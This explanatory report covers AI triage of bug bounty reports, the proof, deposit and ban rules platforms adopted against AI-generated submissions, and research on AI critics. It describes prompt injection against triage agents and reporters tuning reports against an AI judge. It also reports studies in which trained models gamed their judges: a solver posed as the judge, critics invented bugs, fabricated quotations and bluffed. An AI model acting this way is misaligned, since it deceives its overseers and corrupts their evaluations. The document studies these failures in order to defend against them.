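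### What the platforms use, and what they claim for it

In July 2025, HackerOne launched Hai Triage, an AI triage service in which human analysts work alongside the AI (HackerOne, 2025). Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that by November 2026 AI agents were processing close to half of the platform's volume. The agents automatically close reports they classify as clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operations, says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but gives no error rates.

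Accuracy on clear cases depends on who decides that a case is clear. The dangerous mistake is dismissing a real flaw because the report looks like obvious rubbish, as Khalil Shreateh's did to Facebook's engineer. If a reporter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it, which makes appealing much easier than going through HackerOne's formal mediation. But commenting takes almost no effort, so someone who sends reports in bulk can contest every closure. A newcomer who has found a real flaw may not object at all. HackerOne could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing an audit of its automatic closures.

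The figures HackerOne publishes mostly concern speed. Lee reports that in October the platform validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* makes a claim about speed in its title. A customer can't learn from either figure how many verdicts were right.

Other platforms divide the work differently. Bugcrowd said when it announced its AI triage that a member of staff reviewed every submission the AI handled. That protects reporters only if the reviewer would notice a mistake, and someone who has already read a confident AI summary is not an independent judge. Intigriti uses information about the submission, the programme and the researcher, rather than the raw text, to predict whether a report is valid. Elegant writing can't affect these predictions, but they seem bound to favour people with a good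 record. The company also claims 95% accuracy for a separate tool that detects duplicates. That figure means little without the share of reports that are duplicates, because if only 5% were, a tool that never flagged any would score the same.

YesWeHack's *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* promises customers "zero noise, no false positives". Customers should treat this as advertising, because a service could keep the promise by rejecting every doubtful report, and they would never see the ones that described real flaws.

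For bounties on cryptocurrency software, developers can download the *HackenProof Triage Skill*, instructions that Claude or OpenAI's Codex can follow to judge reports sent to the HackenProof platform. The model checks the software version, scope and duplicates, then gives a verdict, a severity rating and comments.

Like the test on HackerOne reports, these systems show that a general model needs local knowledge. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, writes that triage at the software company Splunk needs to take account of the product's design and its known false alarms. At Elastic, many apparent flaws are features. For example, some of its tools fetch data from other computers on purpose. About 40% of reports alleging that someone could overload Elastic's software describe sending huge numbers of requests, which the programme excludes. Elastic's system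 improved most when it was given the company's past acceptance rate for each type of report.

### Can a reporter write for the judge?

Anyone can download HackenProof's instructions, including someone who wants to send it a false report. If its triagers use the same instructions, that person can run them on an AI model and revise the report until the model finds no more problems. The small platform Bugbop deliberately provides this kind of feedback. Its *AI Pre-Submission Check for Bug Reports* (2026) describes a tool that warns reporters before they submit if their report seems to break the programme's rules. The warning can lead an honest reporter to drop a bad report, but it can also show a dishonest one which sentence to change.

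A reporter can get an invalid report past even a fairly accurate judge by rewording and resubmitting it. When given the taxonomy and examples, GPT-5 accepted 14% of invalid reports. If each rewording had an independent 14% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions would pass is nearly 80%. The results for different versions of the same false claim are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but a reporter could raise it by using the judge's objections to revise each version.

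There is good evidence that wording affects AI verdicts. Elastic found that in more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the reporter's language without checking it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites a 2025 study in which renaming variables, without changing what a program did, greatly changed models' judgements of whether the code was vulnerable.

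Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had eight models rate the severity of 240 reports. With every prompt, each model rated at least 45% of the reports higher than the scores that vendors and researchers had agreed on. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use this to install a program for controlling the server. The agreed score recorded no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss as high, as though the attacker had already installed the program.

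They then tried replacing the reporter's story with a form that separates what the test demonstrated from what the reporter claims might follow. One report said that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the original report 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then take over the account, and scored the form 4.2. An earlier version of the form, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, scored 2.4, so a small difference in wording determined whether the same flaw was rated low or medium severity. The researchers also warn that a form gives a reporter who is paid by severity "a precise place to overstate".

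A reporter could hide instructions to the AI in a report, such as telling it to raise the severity. This is called prompt injection, and Elastic considers it the most likely attack on its system. Its agent therefore can't approve a bounty or send messages outside the company, and it never holds the password for its HackerOne account. These precautions stop a manipulated agent from acting on its own, but the engineer who makes the decision still sees its recommendation.

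A fixed test is harder to fool with persuasive writing than a language model is. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads development of XBOW, an AI tool for finding security flaws that reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, on why the tool confirms its findings with ordinary deterministic checks instead of asking a language model. If the triager plants a secret file and checks whether an outsider can read it, persuasive writing will not reveal the file's contents. But the triager has to choose the test, because a reporter who supplies both the attack and the environment it runs in can make harmless behaviour look dangerous.

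These tests all used existing reports that nobody had revised to suit an AI judge, so they didn't measure how far reporters can exploit one. A judge may make more errors than the tests found once reporters know it well. A platform could measure this by giving experienced researchers claims that it knows to be false, letting them revise the reports against a copy of its system, and counting how many eventually pass.

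## Proof requirements, deposits and bans: the rules of 2023 to 2026

Some companies may already be training AI models on the verdicts of real triagers. In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It linked some accounts to security firms that sent thin reports from several accounts at once, apparently to teach a model which findings are valid. Other reports came from novices who let AI agents do the work and from automated systems that reused a template.

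A firm that wants triagers' verdicts as training data gains from a rejection as well as an acceptance, so it has no reason to check a finding before submitting it.

HackerOne's submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, and about 25% of them were still valid. At those rates, a programme that used to receive 100 reports, 25 of them valid, now receives 176, of which 44 are valid. Its triagers have 57 more invalid reports to reject, but they also receive 19 more reports of real flaws. A rule that cut the total back to 100 by turning people away at random would lose those 19 too.

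Bugcrowd's figure looks far worse than HackerOne's, but the two may measure different things. If Bugcrowd was counting reports still waiting, a modest rise in arrivals could explain it. Suppose a team handles 1,000 reports a week and has 270 waiting. If 1,300 start arriving each week, 1,170 will be waiting after three weeks, an increase of 333%.

### What the programmes now ask for

Platforms and vendors responded with rules about who may report a flaw and what they must supply. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) describe many of these rules in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Their paper is the source for the rules of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, and of four platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software: Cantina, Code4rena, Sherlock and Immunefi. They consulted those rules in June and July 2026.

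| Programme | What it demands | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Google's open-source software | Stronger proof | Closed to reports of product vulnerabilities since 1 October 2026 |
| Chrome | A reproducer with little text | Google cut rewards in spring 2026 and raised them in October |
| GitHub | A working demonstration of harm, and a minimum signal | Introduced in May and July 2026 |
| Cantina | A deposit with each report | In force in June 2026 |
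| Node.js | Some signal on HackerOne before a first report | Introduced in February 2026; rewards ended that spring |
| Code4rena | Fewer reports from people with low signal | In force in June 2026 |
| Sherlock | A minimum number and share of valid reports before any payout | In force since July 2023 |
| Immunefi | At most one report a day until a newcomer's first paid report | In force in June 2026 |
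| Bugcrowd | Proof of identity, with limits and bans for poor reporters | Introduced from March to May 2026 |
| Internet Bug Bounty | No new reports | Paused in spring 2026 |

### Proof that a flaw exists and proof that it matters

A researcher writing for Bugcrowd says that AI makes it easy to produce something that looks valid and hard to check it. The researcher contrasts this with a common assumption in computer science, that a valid result is hard to produce but easy to check. Wen and colleagues rely on that assumption when they argue that judging a critique is easier than writing one.

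A reproducer restores much of the judge's advantage, because the triager can run it and return the report if nothing happens. Without one, the triager has to establish that the flaw does not exist, which takes a Microsoft engineer at least an hour. A failed run doesn't prove the software is sound, but under a proof rule the reporter has to show that it isn't. The Bugcrowd post concludes that a report without a reproducible proof shouldn't take up a person's attention.

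Google applied this idea to Chrome in spring 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* quotes the company as preferring concise reports with only a reproducer and whatever else it needs to validate and route the issue. Google's own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so the company had little use for a long write-up.

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* also makes a reproducer harder to fake. The reporter must attach it as a file with a standard name, so that staff can run it immediately in ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. Reporters may not link to a website instead, run Chrome inside another program, or add code that prints a message such as "EXPLOIT SUCCEEDED". Google therefore controls the environment and looks for the failure itself, which removes much of the risk of a rigged test.

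People who report flaws in Chrome can report a crash first and send a working attack later, preferably within six weeks, while Google works on the fix. The later attack affects the reward.

Since May 2026, GitHub has asked for a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation. It considers a report incomplete if the reporter writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. GitHub welcomes the use of AI tools as long as the reporter validates their output. If a report leads to an improvement but shows no significant security impact, GitHub now sends the reporter branded merchandise instead of money.

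Requiring proof of harm can exclude true reports. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported exposed private keys it had found. According to Oyama and colleagues, triagers closed the reports as informative because GitGuardian had not proved that anyone could exploit the keys. To prove this, GitGuardian would have had to use the keys to attack someone's live system.

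Khalil Shreateh had the opposite problem at Facebook, which refused to pay him because he had proved his flaw on real people's accounts. An honest reporter may therefore have no permitted way to meet a strict standard of proof. The owner of a leaked key is much better placed to test it, and can check whether it matches one in use and what it opens without breaking into anything. A proof rule works best where the reporter can run the software on their own computer, as with Chrome, and worst where the flaw exists only in someone else's live system.

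Proof of harm also can't settle who is responsible for preventing it. GitHub says many reports describe attacks in which a user downloads a malicious project or gives an AI tool text that an attacker wrote. It often finds these reports well written and technically accurate, but rejects them because the user chose to trust the content.

### Google's proof rule and the freeze that followed

Google's programme for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go, tried a stricter proof rule in March 2026. Google asked for better evidence in the statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), although the article makes it sound like a ban on AI. For some groups of projects, reporters would have to reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source code, or get a fix accepted by the project. Google complained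 that many AI-generated reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described problems with little effect on security.

About six months later, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in this programme. It said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

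The proof rule did not keep the programme open, and it is unclear why. Reporters may have ignored it, so someone still had to open each report to see what was missing. They may also have attached evidence that looked adequate but wasn't, since maintainers reject AI-written reproducers more often than others. Or most of the bad reports may have been about projects the rule did not cover. A proof rule saves a person's time only if software can run the reproducer and automatically send back reports whose reproducer fails.

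The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggest. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that it doesn't affect earlier reports or those about the supply chain, meaning ways an attacker could tamper with code before it reaches users. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it suggests that researchers look for flaws covered by its other bounties or submit security improvements to a programme that pays for them.

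### Deposits and track records

Cantina's deposit resembles the fee for invalid reports that Laszka and colleagues proposed in 2016, except that Cantina returns the money if the reporter was wrong in good faith. The platform keeps the deposit if it considers the report spam or low-effort AI work.

Because of this leniency, the deposit gives reporters less reason to check. In the earlier example, where each check cost $30, reporters would check only if the fee exceeded $37.50. If Cantina's staff recognise only one in four unchecked false reports as careless, the deposit would have to exceed $150 to have the same effect. If reporters used AI checks that cost 50 cents each, the deposit would only have to exceed $2.50.

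Cantina also has to judge how much effort the reporter made, which may be harder than judging the flaw, and it keeps the deposit if it decides the effort was too small. Oyama and colleagues add that deposits are harder on researchers who lack ordinary bank accounts. But a deposit is one of the few rules that would charge a firm for using triagers as free trainers, provided the platform recognises the firm's reports as spam.

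Other programmes rely on the reporter's past record. Node.js is the strictest and doesn't accept HackerOne reports from people with no signal. A newcomer who finds a flaw in Node.js has to earn signal on another programme first or contact the project some other way. Code4rena accepts reports from people with low signal but limits them to fewer submissions.

Researchers below Sherlock's required number and share of valid reports can still report a flaw, but the platform withholds payment. This avoids rejecting a real report because of who sent it, though it gives newcomers less reason to search, since their first valid finding may earn nothing.

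In July 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced an invitation-only tier for people who have found one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one, while a low one earns $250 in the public programme and $1,000 in the private one. GitHub says researchers will earn more by submitting better reports rather than more of them. The qualifying thresholds count only successes, so someone could in principle reach seven low-severity findings by sending hundreds of guesses, but the signal requirement GitHub adopted at the same time makes this difficult.

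### Caps, bans and identity checks

Immunefi's cap hardly affects a newcomer who has found one real flaw. Someone with 100 guesses would need 100 days or 100 accounts to send them all. The cap also ends with the first paid report, so one lucky guess would remove it.

Bugcrowd began in March with penalties for bad behaviour. It permanently bans accounts that send reports in bulk in the hope that some will pay. Ten invalid reports in a row lead to a review and possibly a 30-day suspension if the reporter used AI without adequate checking. For someone whose reports are valid half the time, the chance that any given ten are all invalid is about 0.1%. If only one in five is valid, the chance is 11%, so the rule will sometimes catch people who are inexperienced and unlucky. The review is meant to distinguish them from people who are careless.

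Ten invalid reports, not necessarily in a row, triggered an identity check. A researcher who is right 90% of the time reaches that number after about 100 reports, so reaching it is weak evidence of carelessness. In a later post, Bugcrowd listed ten invalid reports as a ground for a ban. It presumably meant ten in a row, because a lifetime limit of ten would eventually exclude most of its busiest researchers.

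In the same post, Bugcrowd announced that identity checks would be compulsory from May for everyone who reports to the bounty programmes it manages. It had seen people open new accounts to escape penalties, as reporters banned by curl had done. People can easily evade bans and caps if a programme can't recognise them when they return. But a researcher may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and identity checks exclude people in some countries completely.

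Bugcrowd also limited how many open reports a poorly performing account can have. Apple's cap stopped Bynario, which had found real flaws, from reporting another. Bugcrowd's limit is less likely to block a valid report because it spares people with good records, although newcomers may not have one yet.

### When a programme closes

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports in spring 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. HackerOne, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, said instead that people were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The programme had split its payouts 80% for new findings and 20% for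 repairs.

If HackerOne is right, neither better triage nor a proof rule would have solved the problem, because a project with more confirmed flaws than it can fix gains little from another accurate report of a minor flaw.

A project can stop paying bounties and still accept reports. Node.js lost its bounty funding when the Internet Bug Bounty paused, but it continued to accept and triage reports without paying for them. The *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets outsiders report flaws by email while paid rewards are paused. MakePlans, a small scheduling-software company, ended its bounty outright, complaining of reports from scanners and AI, and of reporters who did not understand their own findings or ignored follow-up questions.

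### When do the rules cost more than they save?

Oyama and colleagues built a model to test whether such rules help the vendors they are meant to protect. It extends a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The vendor pays a bounty and fixes the flaw if a researcher finds it first, but suffers a breach if an attacker does. Each searcher's chance of finding a flaw first depends on how hard they search compared with the others.

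The new model adds what the researchers call friction, which is anything the rules require of participants, such as time spent on a reproducer or money put at risk. Experts join the programme until one more expert's expected gain would only just make up for the friction. Attackers avoid it because they never send a report. If friction rises, experts leave and attackers win more of the races.

The model also charges the vendor for triage, in proportion to how much the experts search:

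vendor's cost = damage from attacks + bounties + β × experts' total effort

β is the triage burden, the amount the vendor spends on processing reports for each unit of searching. The base case has ten attackers, a breach that costs the vendor 30 and a bounty of 20.46 for a severe flaw. Oyama and colleagues raise the friction from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The split below between damage and bounties follows from their formulas.

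| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort by each expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Experts' total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Bounties paid | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The remaining experts work harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60%. Excluding triage, the vendor's cost rises by 1.18, but it has to process reports from 5.57 fewer units of effort. The rules therefore lower the vendor's total cost when β × 5.57 is more than 1.18, or when β is above about 0.211.

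That number doesn't translate directly into dollars, but at that point the vendor in the model was spending about 44 cents on triage for every dollar of bounties before the rules came in. To compare that roughly with Microsoft, suppose each of its 10,000 monthly reports takes an hour to triage at $100 an hour. Triage would cost $12 million a year, or 60 cents for each dollar of the $20 million it paid in bounties. At half an hour per report, it would cost 30 cents. By the model's standard, the rules would help Microsoft at 60 cents and hurt it at 30, although the model's other numbers don't describe Microsoft.

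### What the result depends on

Oyama and colleagues chose the two levels of friction to produce the fall from 25.8 experts to 8.8, so it is not a forecast. Nobody has measured how many experts a real proof rule or deposit drives away.

The model's most important omission is spam. All the reports in it come from the experts' searching, and each costs the same to process. The rules exist mainly to keep out worthless reports from other people, but the model leaves out this benefit. In the base case with β at zero, a rule would break even if it also removed spam costing 1.18 to read. That is about 9% of the vendor's cost before triage, and an overwhelmed programme could easily be spending that much on spam. The model is therefore better for showing the loss when a rule deters experts than for deciding whether a particular rule is worthwhile.

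It also assumes that the vendor keeps its bounty fixed when the rules change. In the base case, a vendor that adjusts its bounty never gains from the extra friction, because it can reduce the number of reports more cheaply by offering less. Real vendors do adjust their bounties. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that Google cut the base reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500 in spring 2026, then raised it to $2,000 in October. GitHub lowered its public rewards in July. But lower rewards may no longer reduce the number of reports by much, since curl received more than ever after it stopped paying.

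Having fewer experts look for flaws helps attackers only if the attackers are looking for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research in which the chance that someone else had found the same flaw was under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years, so over a short period attackers may gain much less than they do in the model. Attackers also win most of the races in the model's base case. When the researchers reduced the attackers' share to between 5% and 50%, the rules became worthwhile at a β between 0.03 and 0.20.

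A higher breach cost, by contrast, raises the threshold. The threshold falls to 0.118 if a breach costs 10 instead of 30, and rises to 0.849 if it costs 100. At 100, the bounty no longer attracts any experts after the rules come in, so the comparison is in effect between a programme with an enormous triage bill and no programme. Still, vendors with the most to lose from an attack should be the most reluctant to discourage researchers.

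A platform may not notice when losing experts makes a vendor less safe. In the base case, each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so rewards per researcher and success rates improve.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that uses the vendor's own records. The rules have definitely helped if:

savings on triage and bounties > cost of a breach × fall in valid severe reports

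Suppose a programme receives ten fewer valid severe reports a year and a breach costs $50,000. If the rules save more than $500,000 a year, they are worthwhile even if attackers found and used all ten flaws. If they save less, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may have found only one or two of the flaws. Measuring breaches directly would take far longer than measuring reports. The researchers calculate that a vendor would need to see at least 13 events to detect the fall in reports in the base case, but at least 112 to detect the rise in breaches.

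### Ellis's objection and the programmes' reply

Ellis calls such restrictions "a Band-Aid" and objects to turning away anyone who has found a real flaw. He would rather reduce careless reporting through education and better tools for researchers, and he thinks the main problem is how companies process reports.

GitHub says its signal requirement "isn't a wall", since newcomers get up to four reports before it applies. That should be enough for someone who has found one real flaw and goes straight to GitHub. But HackerOne's allowance of trial reports is shared across programmes, so a beginner who has used it up elsewhere could find a critical flaw in GitHub and be unable to report it through the bounty programme.

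Bugcrowd replies that people without verified identities can still use its vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually don't pay for them. This answers Ellis only if the affected company runs such a programme. Bugcrowd also argues that without limits, careless reports delay the triage of good ones. That is a fair point, and Ellis agrees that careless reports slow things down for everyone.

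Which side is right depends largely on how many reports of real flaws the rules block, and neither GitHub nor Bugcrowd gave a figure when announcing its rules. They could roughly estimate the number by letting a random sample of blocked reporters through and triaging their reports as usual. If those reports contained hardly any real flaws, Ellis's objection would be much weaker.

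## AI critics and the judging of their critiques

Bounty programmes can pay, charge or ban reporters but can't retrain them. A developer who uses an AI model as a critic can choose what to reward it for in training and test it on thousands of cases with known answers. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2022, and in one of the latest the critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, as a bounty reporter does.

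### The argument and its premises

The argument for critique-of-critique oversight has three premises: checking work is easier than producing it, judging a critique is easier than writing one, and the same holds at every higher level. If all three are true, someone who can neither do the work nor find its flaws could still supervise it by judging critiques at a high enough level.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a logic puzzle that fits the first two premises well. The solver must set each variable in a long formula to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Finding such a setting can be very hard, and checking one means going through all the clauses. A critique names a single clause that fails, so the judge only has to check that clause. A false critique is just as easy to expose, because it has to name a clause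 too.

Other criticisms are harder to check. If a critic says that a summary leaves out the main point of a story, the judge has to read the story. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a study of AI debates, used mathematics because people can often check a counterexample or an invalid step even when they can't check the whole solution. The study also allowed a critique to be rejected for making too many claims, although no critic in it did so.

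The argument also depends on the critic reporting the flaws. If a critic reports 60% of serious flaws and the judge accepts 90% of those reports, 54% of the serious flaws are identified. A perfect judge could raise that only to 60%, and further levels of review could not raise it further if they considered only what the critic wrote. To exceed 60%, a judge would have to search the work itself, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

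### More real flaws found, and more invented ones

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries, including some that other people had written with a deliberately hidden flaw. Those who saw up to eight AI critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

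In a study by Saunders and colleagues, the people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms made with AI help and 73% of those made without it. But people with AI help wrote more criticisms, so they produced more valid ones (0.96 per summary, compared with 0.62 for people working alone) and more invalid ones (about 0.39, compared with 0.23).

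Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded the changes, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Another model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

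CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by making the critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training.

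When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they were mostly doing triage.

The inserted bugs also made the critiques easier to judge. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained only on unaltered code, where the contractors had no such description, performed much worse, and warned that contractors might struggle to check obscure claims or to notice what a critique had missed. Contractors could therefore judge a critique most easily when they already knew the answer, but somebody supervising work beyond their own ability would not know it.

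In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it named a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found flaws the first contractor had missed, but some of the difference could also come from persuasion. The researchers could have measured this effect by including some critiques they knew were false.

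### Do further levels help?

Wen and colleagues tested the higher levels directly. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from five kinds of exam, with 64 questions from each. At the first level, people answered the questions themselves. At the second, they read two earlier answers and the reasoning behind them before giving their own. At the third, they also read two critiques of those answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column shows the result of a majority vote among several critiques, which the researchers treat as taking as much effort as one critique of critiques.

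| Exam | Own answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the amount of work behind the final answer. The critique of critiques scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than the vote, or one question in 64. A third level of critique, tried only in English and mathematics, did somewhat better, scoring 3.9 and 2.6 points higher than the best vote, respectively.

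Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques written by AI models on exams too hard for most participants. On the harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right and the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 63%. People who read the model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques got 70%. The score fell to 66% when the third level was added.

Across two exams and two models, people were more accurate than the AI output they judged in 10 of 12 comparisons. This supports the idea that a weaker judge can improve on a stronger system's work. The evidence for adding levels is weaker, because the third level did worse than the second in three of the four combinations of exam and model, though only by one to three questions each time. The researchers had also removed all questions that the models always got wrong, where a supervisor most needs to notice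 errors.

AI judges did badly on such questions. When both answers or critiques it was given were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only 1% to 2% of the time at every level. When one was right and one was wrong, it was correct 52% to 56% of the time. These were small models from 2024, and current ones should be much better at telling right from wrong. But even a good judge will find it hard to reach the right answer if both critiques miss the same flaw.

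### Checking that the named flaw exists

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a second check to stop its critic from inventing flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model called a verifier to find problems in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it for matching the scores that human experts had given:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

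This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0.5 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier received the full reward of 1 even if the flaw it reported did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, a step they call meta-verification. They multiplied the reward by this model's rating, so a verifier that gave the right score but reported a nonexistent flaw could lose the whole reward.

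The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verification model, and the researchers had trained the verifier to earn high ratings from it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what that model rates highly. In a later stage, the researchers found that labels from their fully automated process agreed well with experts' judgements.

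Shao and colleagues say that checking named flaws is easier than finding flaws from scratch and that models need fewer examples to learn it. That supports the second premise, at least for mathematical proofs. But checking named flaws helps only against false criticisms. To miss fewer flaws, DeepSeek runs the verifier many times, and for the hardest problems it looks for a proof that passes all 64 runs. If each run had an independent 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be less than one in a million. But if the model can't recognise that kind of error at all, running it 64 times is no better than running it once.

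*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) judges a critique by whether it helps. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises the answer. The researchers keep the critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate relevance check, which is meant to exclude vague comments that happened to precede a good revision. This resembles a developer confirming a flaw report by fixing the flaw. But the method requires a known correct answer, and it discards valid criticism that the stronger model failed to use.

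### When the critic gains by persuading the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an AI critic given much the same incentive as a bounty reporter. The researchers trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether its final answers were right. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge accepted a wrong answer.

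The solver was first trained without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add comments posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions had them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If it voted for the solver in a share r of those votes, then:

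solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the slightly higher peak, because for most tasks they would have no correct answers to help them decide when to stop training.

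In most runs the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. The critic gets no reward if it admits that a solution is right and the judge casts all eight votes for the solver, but it gets a reward of 0.125 if it raises a quibble that changes one vote. Bounty reporters who lose nothing by sending a false report have the same reason not to check it. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguous wording in the problem.

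In early trials without length limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which kept the problem under control. They think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also acknowledge that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

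The critic mostly bluffed when the judge was even weaker, could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold or capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge without a reply, although the solver also began to use capitals and accuse the critic.

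Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for telling the truth, which they checked against the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or wouldn't change its verdict. So a critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to convince a weak judge.

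In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an untrained critic helps a judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same type could agree or disagree. They scored the judge with equal weight on right and wrong answers, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything. The table compares the judge's score with and without a critic.

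| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also did much less checking when it had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. GitLab's engineers take a similar risk when they trust HackerOne's validation without repeating it. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation of when critics help as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

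They found no benefit from letting the two sides reply to each other, whereas replies helped the weakest judge in the DeepMind experiment. One likely reason is that nobody had trained their critics to win, so the critics made fewer bluffs for a reply to expose.

### MDASH: debate followed by proof

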